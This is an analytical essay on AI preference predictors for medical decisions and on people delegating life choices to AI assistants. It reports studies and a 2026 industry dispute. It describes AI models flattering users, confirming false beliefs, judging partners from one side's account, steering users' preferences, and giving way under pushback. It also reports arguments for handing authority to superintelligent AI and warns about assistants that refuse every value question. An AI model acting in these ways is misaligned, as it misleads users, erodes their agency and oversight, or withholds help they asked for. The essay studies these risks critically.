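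Annette Rid and David Wendler designed the first predictor for cases like S's. Researchers would ask a large sample of the population what treatment they would want in various medical situations, and record details such as their age, gender and insurance status. They would build an algorithm that links these details to treatment choices. Doctors would enter her details, and the algorithm would estimate how likely it is that she would have refused tube feeding.

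Critics objected that S's own values and reasons play no part in this. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Developers would fine-tune the model, training it further on text by or about S so that its answers resemble hers. They could give her medical records more weight than her shopping history by training the model on them more often.

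| | Rid and Wendler's predictor | Personalised predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Survey answers from many people, plus the patient's age, gender and so on | The patient's medical records, questionnaires, emails, blog posts, social media activity and purchases |
| How it works | Links characteristics to treatment choices | Fine-tunes a language model on the patient's material |
| What comes out | The choice that people like her would probably make | The choice she would probably make, how sure she would be, and how far she would want her family involved |

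The personalised predictor is still mostly a proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues had not yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype when they replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

### How accurate the predictions are

Nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of a patient who can't express any. Even if she recovers, she may no longer want what she wanted before. Researchers therefore test predictors mainly by asking competent people what they would want in imaginary situations and comparing their answers with the predictions. People may choose differently when they are really ill, but tests of how well relatives predict a patient's choices have the same weakness.

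*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) tested several machine-learning methods on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The predictor was up to 70.6% accurate, about as accurate as relatives.

Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports similar results for GPT-4. Given sample answers from an experiment in which people choose between treatments with different features, GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of further choices. In one test, its accuracy rose from 53% after five sample questions to 64% after ten, then levelled off. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues caution in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that such results concern average choices in fairly uniform data. It is unclear whether the models can recognise a patient with unusual preferences.

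Earp and colleagues also cite a more impressive figure of about 85%. Scientists at Stanford and Google DeepMind gave language models transcripts of long interviews with 1,052 people and had the models answer a social survey as those people would. The 85% is the rate at which the models matched people's answers, divided by the rate at which people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the models would have matched only 68% of the answers (0.85 × 0.80). Earp and colleagues point out that 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives manage, but the survey study doesn't show that a model can achieve it, least of all for choices about medical treatment.

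Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that these models were given the whole interview as input when they answered. She expects a fine-tuned model to do worse because it would have to rely on what it had learned from years of emails.

Relatives' 68% accuracy is well above the 50% that a coin toss would achieve on a yes-or-no question, so it seems unfair of Earp and colleagues to write in 2024 that their accuracy hovers around chance. But we also need to know how well a crude guess would do. If 70% of people would refuse a treatment, anyone who predicts that everybody refuses it will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the individuals.

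GPT-4 is far behind today's models, so accuracy may improve, but people's inconsistency limits how accurate predictions can be. If a man would choose monitoring on six days out of ten and surgery on the other four, even a perfect model of him could predict his choice on a random day only 60% of the time.

### Whether a correct prediction respects autonomy

In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni denies that doctors respect a patient's autonomy just by giving him the treatment he would have preferred. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reconstruct his argument in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*. Suppose a doctor secretly gives a competent patient a placebo because she reasonably believes he would want one. If matching his values were enough to respect his autonomy, she would have respected it, but she plainly hasn't. Annoni concludes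 that matching an unconscious patient's values isn't enough either.

Earp and colleagues reply that respect for autonomy requires different things in different circumstances. A competent patient's current choices have clear priority, and deceiving him undermines them. An unconscious patient can't choose, so doctors should look to any advance directive he wrote, and then to the values he held when he was competent. Earp and colleagues add that if autonomy required a patient to consent explicitly to each treatment at the time, following an advance directive would violate it too.

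The reply deals with the placebo case, but the comparison with advance directives is weaker, because a patient whose old emails are fed into a model may not have made any decision, as the writer of a directive has. Funer and Hempeler argue in *From Inferring Preferences to Enabling Choice* that a patient's deliberate statement of what he wants respects autonomy more robustly than even a highly accurate prediction. A prediction can help match his treatment to his commitments, but it can't by itself give him control. Annoni thinks predictors may still be worth developing because they could honor a patient's identity and relieve relatives of some of their burden.

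In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox make the stronger claim that only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy. They think respect requires understanding the patient's reasons, which comes from knowing him and his story. Earp and colleagues had already offered a good reply in their 2024 proposal. A relative might know from a recent conversation that a patient doesn't want a certain treatment, but not know why. If doctors follow her report, few people would say the doctors have failed to respect him.

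Starke and Jox are more persuasive about what would happen in practice. If a predictor were known to be more accurate than relatives, a daughter who disagreed with it would find it hard to insist on her own view, and the predictor would in effect decide. In their 2026 review, Earp and colleagues answer that families needn't use it, and that hospitals should make clear that people remain responsible. They also concede that a language model's answers can change with the wording of a question, and that the strongest case for a predictor requires it to be significantly more accurate than existing methods.

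The review also accepts Schwan's suggestion that a predictor should look for the treatment that best fits the patient's values, even if he would have chosen another. For example, a patient might refuse a drip only because he is terrified of needles. This is a sensible aim, but it makes accuracy harder to test. The usual tests compare predictions with what people say they would choose, so a predictor that rightly discounted the fear of needles would get a lower score.

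### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani argues that a personalised predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful. Suppose S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube. Her family would do better to read the message, because they could see when she wrote it and whether she was joking, and fine-tuning removes that context. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model would still produce an answer, perhaps in a style very like hers, but it would be based on patterns in other people's text. Her family might not notice this reliance on other people's text, which personalisation was supposed to correct.

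Marchegiani would instead use AI to search a patient's records and show the family the relevant passages word for word, with their dates and sources. This seems better whenever such passages exist. But some evidence about a person lies in a pattern across choices that reveal little individually. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) used 20 of each respondent's choices about kidney allocation to predict the same person's other choices. Small neural networks, each fitted only to one respondent's choices, reached 82% accuracy in one version of the task and 76% in another. A relative reading through the same 20 choices might well have missed the pattern.

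Language models that saw the same 20 choices hardly improved. So the study suggests that Marchegiani's dilemma leaves out a possibility, but supports her doubts about using language models to exploit it.

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* that even a predictor that relies on other people's data could help doctors judge a patient's best interests when they aren't trying to reproduce the decision he would make himself.

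### A patient who could decide for himself

These designers didn't have patients like the man with prostate cancer in mind. Earp and colleagues say that predictions shouldn't override the choices of people who can still decide, but he hasn't chosen a treatment for a prediction to override. Starke and Jox mention people like him only in passing, when they warn that patients may be tempted to delegate to "digital twins" even when they can decide, because "decision making is so much easier if a machine does it for you." He likes delegating because it is easier, so Starke and Jox need a further reason for their warning.

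Suppose the man tells his urologist to run a predictor on his emails and medical records and give him whatever treatment it picks. She would have to guess what an unconscious patient wants, but she can ask this man. He would rather not choose a treatment, though he may not mind answering smaller questions, such as whether he would accept a given risk of incontinence to avoid years of tests, or travel every day for several weeks to avoid an operation. A predictor could work from ten or twenty such answers, none of which commits him to a treatment. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of Earp's colleagues, is developing a method that asks patients to choose in sample scenarios. The man would supply the values and leave the weighing to the program, much as he could tell his urologist what he fears and let her choose.

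Even if an AI system accurately predicts which treatment a patient would choose, he hasn't chosen it yet, and the prediction is only a recommendation until he agrees. Similarly, a pollster may be almost certain how someone will vote but still can't cast the ballot for him.

Whether a predictor suits a patient depends on why he doesn't want to choose. If he wants a better judge than himself, he should ask his urologist, because a program that accurately imitates him also imitates his mistakes. For example, he may be overestimating how much he would mind incontinence, and a program trained on his emails won't correct for that.

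A predictor may also disappoint a man who wants someone else to take responsibility. If the urologist chooses surgery and it goes badly, he can tell himself that it was her decision. A program meant to choose as he would have offers less comfort, and it can't be held responsible for the result. It would best suit someone who trusts his own preferences but hates working out which option fits them.

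### Fifteen people train an AI to speak for them

A person who prefers others to decide for him may not have a preference to predict until he starts thinking about the choice. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 people in Singapore, all over 40, who were working out what they wanted with the help of an AI agent. They trained the agent to speak for them about cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if they ever lost the capacity to decide. They were planning ahead, not avoiding a decision they faced now, but they were competent and could say whether the agent represented them accurately.

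Participants first told the agent what they valued in daily life and in medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept in order to live longer. They then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable illness to the last weeks of life. In each, they decided whether they would want CPR before seeing what the agent recommended and why. Sim and colleagues ran the agent on GPT-4o and gave it each participant's answers from the previous round.

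Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). But the individual choices that Sim and colleagues list show that the agent's recommendation matched what the participant had chosen in only 56 cases (75%). In the other nine cases of agreement, the agent recommended the opposite and the participant then sided with it.

Even 75% overstates how well the agent understood people. Someone who knew only the most popular answer to each scenario, and nothing about the participants, would have been right 53 times. The agent made 60 recommendations after the first scenario, and 57 of them matched the participant's choice in the previous scenario. One participant complained that it was "very agreeable." The agent did badly when a new situation changed people's minds, though it did well when they stuck to their previous answer.

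The nine people-and-scenario pairs in which participants adopted the agent's view are the most relevant to the man with prostate cancer. Perhaps the agent's reasons helped them discover what they wanted. One woman said she didn't know how to speak for herself, but the agent gave her words for what she was feeling. Another felt that the agent was training *her* to plan properly. Or perhaps a fluent explanation persuaded them to change their minds. The study doesn't show which, but either way the agent was changing the preferences it was supposed to represent. A predictor that does this can match someone's preferences more often without learning anything about him.

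Sim and colleagues had participants record their own choices first, partly to keep them from trusting the agent too much. A person who won't make their own choice doesn't have that protection. They would see the prediction before forming a view, and might adopt it just because the agent offered it.

The same risk arises with proposals to let a conversational AI handle part of the consent process. Such a system could explain surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring, answer the same question as many times as the patient asked it, and leave the decision to him, all without predicting his choice. But if it had also forecast his decision, it might present the options in a way that led him toward it. A hospital that used both tools would do better to give him a neutral explanation before showing him any forecast.

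### What his permission adds

The man with prostate cancer asked for a preference predictor, whereas an unconscious patient may never have heard of one. He therefore has some control that a prediction alone would not give him. He chose how his treatment would be selected, and he can reject the result or go back to his urologist. Earp and colleagues (2024) suggest that if people can accept or decline a predictor in advance, the decision to use it is itself an instance of self-determination. That seems even clearer when the person is awake and can change his mind.

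His permission also answers much of Annoni's objection, because he consents to the arrangement and then to the treatment, while the patient who secretly received a placebo had no say. He also differs from the Deferential Wife, since the predictor is supposed to follow his values rather than someone else's wishes. That could change if the predictor's owner had a stake in the answer. A hospital that earned more from surgery could tilt the predictor slightly toward surgery, and he and his urologist might not notice. One of Sim's participants said that trust would depend on who runs and owns the bot.

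For the permission to be valid, he needs to know roughly what he is relying on. His urologist should tell him that the predictor estimates what he would choose, not which treatment is medically best. He should also know what information it uses and how often it is wrong.

Ballantyne and Style propose having a predictor fill in a draft advance directive while a person is still competent, so that the person can correct it. Earp and colleagues welcome the idea. A similar approach could give the man with cancer more control. He could ask for a draft decision about his cancer, with the reasons set out in a few sentences. Many people find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to write one. But if he approved the draft without reading it, it would add little to his control.

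### A predictor that is right 75% of the time

Suppose a hundred men with early prostate cancer let a predictor choose for them, and for 75 of them it picks the treatment they would have chosen after careful thought. The invented figures in this table show what a single accuracy figure can leave out.

| What the men would have chosen | Predictor picks monitoring | Predictor picks surgery | Predictor picks radiotherapy | Correct |
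|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (60 men) | 54 | 4 | 2 | 90% |
| Surgery (25 men) | 8 | 15 | 2 | 60% |
| Radiotherapy (15 men) | 7 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| All 100 men | 69 | 21 | 10 | 75% |

The predictor works well for men who want monitoring, the most popular option, and badly for those who want radiotherapy. A rule that gave everyone monitoring would be right for 60 men, so using personal data adds only 15 correct predictions.

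Errors could also be more common for some social groups than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects both cultural differences and historical mistrust. A predictor that learns from such records may treat mistrust of hospitals as a preference about treatment. If a man once refused an operation because he didn't trust the surgeon, the predictor might wrongly infer that he dislikes surgery.

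The mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Fifteen of the 25 men who get the wrong treatment are monitored. They can usually switch later, though the cancer may spread in the meantime. The other ten get surgery or radiotherapy they wouldn't have chosen, and they can't undo the effects.

Each man sees only his own result, and its chance of being right depends on which treatment the predictor picks: 78% for monitoring (54 out of 69), 71% for surgery (15 out of 21) and 60% for radiotherapy (6 out of 10). A urologist could reasonably offer monitoring based on the prediction, provided the man agrees and knows he can switch. Before surgery or radiotherapy, she should talk to him about what he might regret. For every hundred men, that means 31 extra conversations and a chance to prevent all ten irreversible mistakes. If the predictor picks surgery, for example, she can ask how he would feel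 about needing pads for the rest of his life, and his answer may well be more informative than the prediction.

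## Handing life decisions to AI assistants

A man who doesn't want to choose his own cancer treatment can describe his case to a general AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and ask what he should do. He doesn't have to wait for a hospital to offer him a preference predictor, and he can also ask the same assistant whether to sell his house and how to answer his brother's letter.

In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "AI delegation" for cases in which someone bases a consequential decision on an AI's answer with little checking, comparison or thought. Merely asking an AI for advice doesn't count. The term is broader than authorising an AI to decide, because a person can follow advice unthinkingly without authorising anything. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies so far record what people intend to do or say they do,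 so nobody knows how common such delegation is.

### What people ask Claude to decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the study used language models to read the conversations. A small model screened out those that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" in three categories.

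| Category | What happens in the conversation | A severe case | Moderate or severe conversations studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms doubtful beliefs or supplies false ones | Claude agrees that the government is plotting against the user | 7,200 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user leaves moral judgments to Claude | The user trusts nobody else's ethical guidance | 7,883 |
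| Action distortion potential | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to Claude | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life | 13,172 |

Severe cases were rare. The most common type was reality distortion potential, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types were less common, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. When moderate cases are included, handing over decisions and actions is the most common type. If the 13,172 conversations are all the moderate and severe cases in the sample, they make up just under 0.9% of it.

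That average is misleading about life decisions because about 40% of the conversations were about software, where below 1% had moderate or severe potential in at least one category. The figure was around 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and around 5% for those about health.

Users often delegated decisions about love. Some had Claude write their messages to a romantic interest over 50 to 100 exchanges, including emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. They sent each message almost unchanged and came back for the next. Others let Claude make decisions about careers, money, parenting or medical treatment, and some asked it to "think instead of me."

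About 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. Some wrote "It wasn't me," and others blamed Claude for making them do stupid things. Sharma and colleagues regard this figure as a minimum, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to go back and tell the assistant.

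The figures are rough. On a test set, the larger model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. The conversations are also a year old, and newer models may behave differently.

### Whether users approve

In a separate sample of over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential in any of the three categories received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that users had acted on a decision or a value judgment that wasn't really theirs. But they were above average where users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

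Sharma and colleagues worry that developers who train assistants to please users may end up encouraging this kind of reliance. They also allow that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer." They can't distinguish between these possibilities from their data. A thumbs up records how someone felt at the time, and a user who is glad to have his messages written for him may later wish he had written them himself. To find out whether users endorse the habit on reflection, researchers would have to ask the same people again months later.

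The categories don't settle it either, because someone who calmly decides to let Claude plan his finances, and never regrets it, could receive the same rating as someone who can no longer decide anything alone. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and say deference isn't bad in itself. They say a doctor also creates "disempowerment potential" because she controls her patients' prescriptions and much of what they know about their health. In their view, an assistant actually disempowers a person only if it leaves him with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit his values. This is close to autonomy as accord, since a user who gave up all control but got a life that suited him would not count as disempowered.

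In the summer of 2025, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues gave an online questionnaire to 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week (*Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 2026). They recruited participants through a survey website and a newsletter for Microsoft interns, so the sample doesn't represent young Americans in general. Seventy-four participants agreed somewhat or strongly that they were dependent on chatbots.

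Their dependence was fairly mild. These 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, while the rest used them several times a week, and only five of the 74 mentioned companionship. Even they tended to disagree with the statements on the usual questionnaires about AI dependence. For example, most of them strongly disagreed that they couldn't bear to lose access.

Participants described using chatbots frequently, wanting to save time, and letting chatbots do some of their thinking. The decisions they handed over ranged from where to eat to "work, health, and life decisions." One felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. A programmer who now mostly reviewed AI-written code thought their coding skills were starting to waste away. Milton and colleagues didn't test anyone's skills, so this is evidence only of how people feel about their abilities.

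Some of these answers suggest that people keep up a habit they don't endorse. One participant admitted turning to chatbots too quickly, despite knowing it would probably be good to do the work without them. Others thought chatbots helped them make the right decisions. People are probably more likely to mention worries when a questionnaire is about "dependence". Neither study measured what role participants *wanted* an AI to have, as the Control Preferences Scale does for doctors.

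### A urologist and an assistant compared

It seemed defensible for the man with prostate cancer to let his urologist choose because she is an expert, owes him loyalty, answers for what she does, decides only about his prostate, and will stop when he tells her to. An AI assistant does worse on most of these points.

An assistant can know the results of the prostate cancer trials as well as a urologist does, but it often lacks an independent view of the case. The urologist has the patient's scans and biopsy, while the assistant has only what he types. This matters even more outside medicine. Claude told some users that their partners were "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side of the quarrel. Assistants also tend to agree with people. In some of the conversations about health, Claude began cautiously but gave way when the user pushed back, so it was hardly deciding for them.

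A doctor who agrees to choose for a patient takes on a duty to choose for the patient's sake. An AI assistant's obligations are more divided. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's rules let developers direct the model within boundaries set by OpenAI, and let users direct it within the limits set by both. An insurer's assistant would therefore work under the insurer's instructions as well as the patient's. Doctors have employers too, but they are expected, professionally and legally, to put the patient first.

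Training could also pull an assistant away from its users' interests. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, a program that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over for the user, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to pick the best. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as randomly chosen ones would have been.

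Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno go a little too far when they say that delegating to an AI involves no professional responsibility, liability or recourse, since a family has already sued over the death of a young user who was intensely attached to a companion chatbot. But if the man regrets his surgery, he can ask his urologist to explain herself, complain to her regulator, or sue. He has nothing comparable against an assistant that told him to leave his job. Like a preference predictor, an assistant offers little comfort to someone who delegates to escape blame.

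Deferring to an AI assistant differs from deferring to a doctor most in scope. A urologist doesn't tell her patient how to answer his brother, but an assistant will help with that, his diet and his divorce, and nothing in the arrangement sets a limit on what he can ask about. One group of users consulted Claude before almost everything they did, even asking whether to shower or eat first.

Deferring to an AI assistant is easier to stop than deferring to a person. The man can close the app without offending anyone, or get a second opinion from a rival assistant within a minute. If he asks about surgery, his urologist still has to talk to him and get his consent before she operates, but no one checks with him before he sends a text or resigns from his job.

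### Delegating without ever deciding to

Someone who takes an AI assistant's advice keeps the final say, so they release nobody from a duty and need no valid waiver. The conditions for a valid waiver become relevant when they let an AI system act for them, for example by sending messages or moving their money.

Some of those conditions are hard to meet. He needs the capacity to hand the matter over, but about one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and an app can't easily tell whether a user has that capacity. He has to understand roughly what he is handing over, and even a technical-sounding question like "How much should I put into my pension?" depends on how much he cares about the present. He should also set limits, since "sort things out with my brother" could cover an apology or a lawsuit. He has to be able to withdraw his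 permission before the system acts on it.

A person may also hand over decisions gradually. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot in January where to eat. By March it is drafting her difficult emails, in June she asks it whether to change jobs, and by December she consults it before every decision. Each request is reasonable, and she never decides to let an AI run her life. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) write in *Situating Vulnerability* that in such cases decisions "migrate to the system."

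Her position is worse in one way than that of the man who tells his urologist to choose, because he considered the arrangement and wanted it. She accepted a hundred pieces of advice without ever agreeing to always take it. Garnett would probably still credit her with second-order autonomy because she can stop whenever she likes, but that ability does little for her if she hasn't noticed the habit.

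She may also find it hard to stop once she notices. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill needn't matter, since a sailor with satellite navigation can manage without steering by the stars. They make an exception for the skills people need to see their situation accurately, work out what they value and act on it. She would need those skills to judge whether the chatbot's advice suits her. If they fade, she still has the right to take her decisions back but is less able to tell when she should. How often this happens is unknown. According to Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, there is almost no systematic research on how repeatedly delegating to AI affects people's ability to think decisions through.

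Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time, much as the urologist should ask at each scheduled test whether the man still wants her to decide. The woman could also write down her own answer before asking the chatbot, at least for decisions she would mind getting wrong.

### Whether the user is under someone else's rule

Garnett objects to the Deferential Wife's life because she treats her husband's wishes as weighty reasons in themselves. His examples all involve people deferring to other people, so applying his account to AI requires inference.

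Most people who let an AI assistant decide for them seem to be deferring to its expertise, as they would to a doctor's. The man with prostate cancer wants the assistant's judgment and has no interest in pleasing it. If he learned that it had recommended surgery only because its maker had a deal with a surgical clinic, he would surely ignore the recommendation.

A small number of users are harder to excuse. Sharma and colleagues examined 539 conversations that their classifier had flagged because users treated Claude as an authority. In the largest group, users saw it as an expert or mentor. In others, they called it "Master", asked its permission to do everyday things and said that they submitted to it. Some of this was role-play. A user who meant it would be treating Claude's word as a reason, whatever Claude said, much as the Deferential Wife treats her husband's. Such a user has given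 up first-order autonomy to the same extent as she has, even though it's odd to say that a program rules someone if it has no wishes of its own.

Garnett's objection also applies, in a different form, when an assistant promotes aims that aren't the user's. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that assistants absorb values from their training and from companies' decisions, and that people who take the answers as neutral may adopt those values without knowing it. If an assistant slightly favors careers over family life, a user who asks it about job offers for ten years may end up living far from his parents, though he would have stayed near them had he thought it over himself. He doesn't know about the company's wishes, so he isn't deferring to them. He is more like the patient in Garnett's example would be if that patient had never seen the email about the doctor's grudge. Garnett begins from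 the idea that self-rule means not being ruled by someone else, and a life steered by hidden aims seems to fall short of that even without practical deference.

Every adviser has values, but the man can ask his urologist about hers and take them into account. An assistant's leanings are harder to detect, partly because they may not reflect any one person's opinions and partly because each user sees only his own conversations.

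### What developers tell their assistants to do

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values. Two of them conflict when a user wants to be told what to do. Faithfulness to human intent is a reason to tell him. Facilitating human agency, as Newsroom America summarises it, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

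Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that tries to reconcile them. It says that a model that privately decides what a user "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for his. The model should consider how he might respond to facts he has overlooked or to a chance to think again. If he is about to send an angry email, for example, it can point out that he may regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people when they are being idiots and then let them go ahead.

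Unlike the email writer, a user who says "you choose" hasn't yet made a choice, but the same reasoning would presumably let the assistant recommend monitoring, explain why, and mention what he might come to regret. It would not let the assistant cancel his appointment with the surgeon on the grounds that he would probably have wanted that. OpenAI describes its new guidance on supporting agency as a set of defaults, which suggests a user can ask for less help with thinking and more plain answers.

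In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Its example is someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. This seems the right test, but Anthropic's researchers couldn't tell from 1.5 million conversations whether people would endorse their reliance, and Claude has to guess unless it asks them.

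Developers could overcorrect. In the experiment with 360 prompts, a direct answer to someone who had left a value judgment to Claude counted as disempowering. To avoid that label, Claude could refuse, turn the question back to the user's own values, or ask for the user's consent. A developer who trained an assistant to refuse or turn back every such question would build mandatory autonomy into software. Asking for consent is much better. The assistant might say that the choice depends on how he feels about years of tests, and ask whether he would like to talk about that or just hear a recommendation. If he wants a recommendation, the assistant should give one.

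### When everyone asks the same adviser

Even if each user is free to delegate, millions of them doing so could harm other people. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry that people who consult the same few systems will make increasingly similar decisions. They cite Kleinberg and Raghavan's work on "algorithmic monoculture", in which reliance on one algorithm can leave a society worse off even though it makes each individual's decisions more accurate.

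Suppose 101 residents vote on whether an old bridge is safe, and each has a 60% chance of being right.

| How residents make up their minds | Chance that one resident is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 60% | about 98% |
| All follow the same assistant | 75% | 75% |

Each resident judges better with the assistant's help, but the vote gets worse because residents now share the assistant's mistakes, which don't cancel out as independent mistakes tend to. The actual loss would be smaller, since real voters read the same newspapers and talk to each other, and so are never fully independent.

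Most evidence that AI makes people more alike comes from research on writing. In controlled studies, generative AI improved individuals' stories and ideas but made them more similar to one another. The effect on life decisions may be different. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that competing models, personalised advice and distrust of AI could keep people's choices diverse, and that AI can also show people options they would never have considered.

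Handing decisions to AI could also weaken people's control over institutions. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people keep the economy, the state and culture roughly in line with human values partly because these systems need people to run them. As AI takes over that work, they argued, people lose influence even if nobody chose that result. Sharma and colleagues add that human-AI teams might speed up this change. If teams whose human members defer too much outcompete the others, a growing share of important work could reflect values that nobody on the team holds.

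These effects could justify regulation even if one person's delegation makes no noticeable difference. Governments restrict car exhaust on the same grounds, mainly by regulating car makers rather than drivers. The case for regulating providers rather than users is stronger for AI assistants. To stop someone from following an assistant's advice about his medical treatment, the state would have to monitor his private conversations and judge how carefully he had thought. It would also have to explain why he may take the same advice from a relative. The uniformity comes from the providers, who could reduce it by presenting several reasonable options when a choice depends on values, disclosing commercial interests, and letting researchers test what their systems tend to recommend.

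Rules for providers can also go too far. Xu and colleagues argue that blanket restrictions on sensitive conversations drive people to less visible systems, such as models they can run themselves, without giving them any human help. They also oppose applying special rules to users just because they belong to a vulnerable group, since someone who was fine before may become vulnerable after a diagnosis. They want assistants to respond to what is happening in the conversation, although they would still give minors extra protection from the start. A rule that forbade assistants to recommend anything would protect society from uniform advice by denying recommendations even to people who have thought about whether they want them and do.

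Limits on handing decisions to an AI assistant are easier to defend when the decisions are made on behalf of others. A defendant is entitled to have the judge decide the sentence herself, so a judge who lets an assistant choose every sentence isn't waiving a right of her own. Only the defendant, if anyone, could release her from that duty.

### The dispute of November 2026

People can easily overlook that difference between their own decisions and other people's in the public argument about AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. By her account, they reason that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing disease, refusing to hand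 over authority would be irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show that the cars are safer.

Mills also recalled that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

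Leaders of rival companies had been saying the opposite, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", according to Castro's (2026) Newsweek report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Altman's colleague Dean Ball told Axios that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

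Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its story. Amodei also complained that rivals talk about human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him.

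Castro suggests that the two sides may be closer than they sound, and on the main question they are, since everyone she quotes wants people to keep control of society. Amodei's distinction is useful there, but it doesn't cover the man who asks an assistant to choose his cancer treatment. The assistant would be doing more than completing a task, though it wouldn't be governing anyone. Designing a drug has an agreed goal, while the choice between surgery and monitoring depends on what he wants from the rest of his life. The comparison with cars has the same limitation. Accident statistics can show who should drive because all passengers want to arrive alive, but choosing a treatment is also like choosing a destination, which the statistics can't settle.

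A society needs a different justification for handing decisions to AI than an individual does. A person can let an assistant choose for him because the decision is his, and he can take it back later. If a government gave an AI system authority over hospitals, that would bind patients who had objected, and none of them could end it alone. Other people's willingness to delegate wouldn't count as the objectors' consent.
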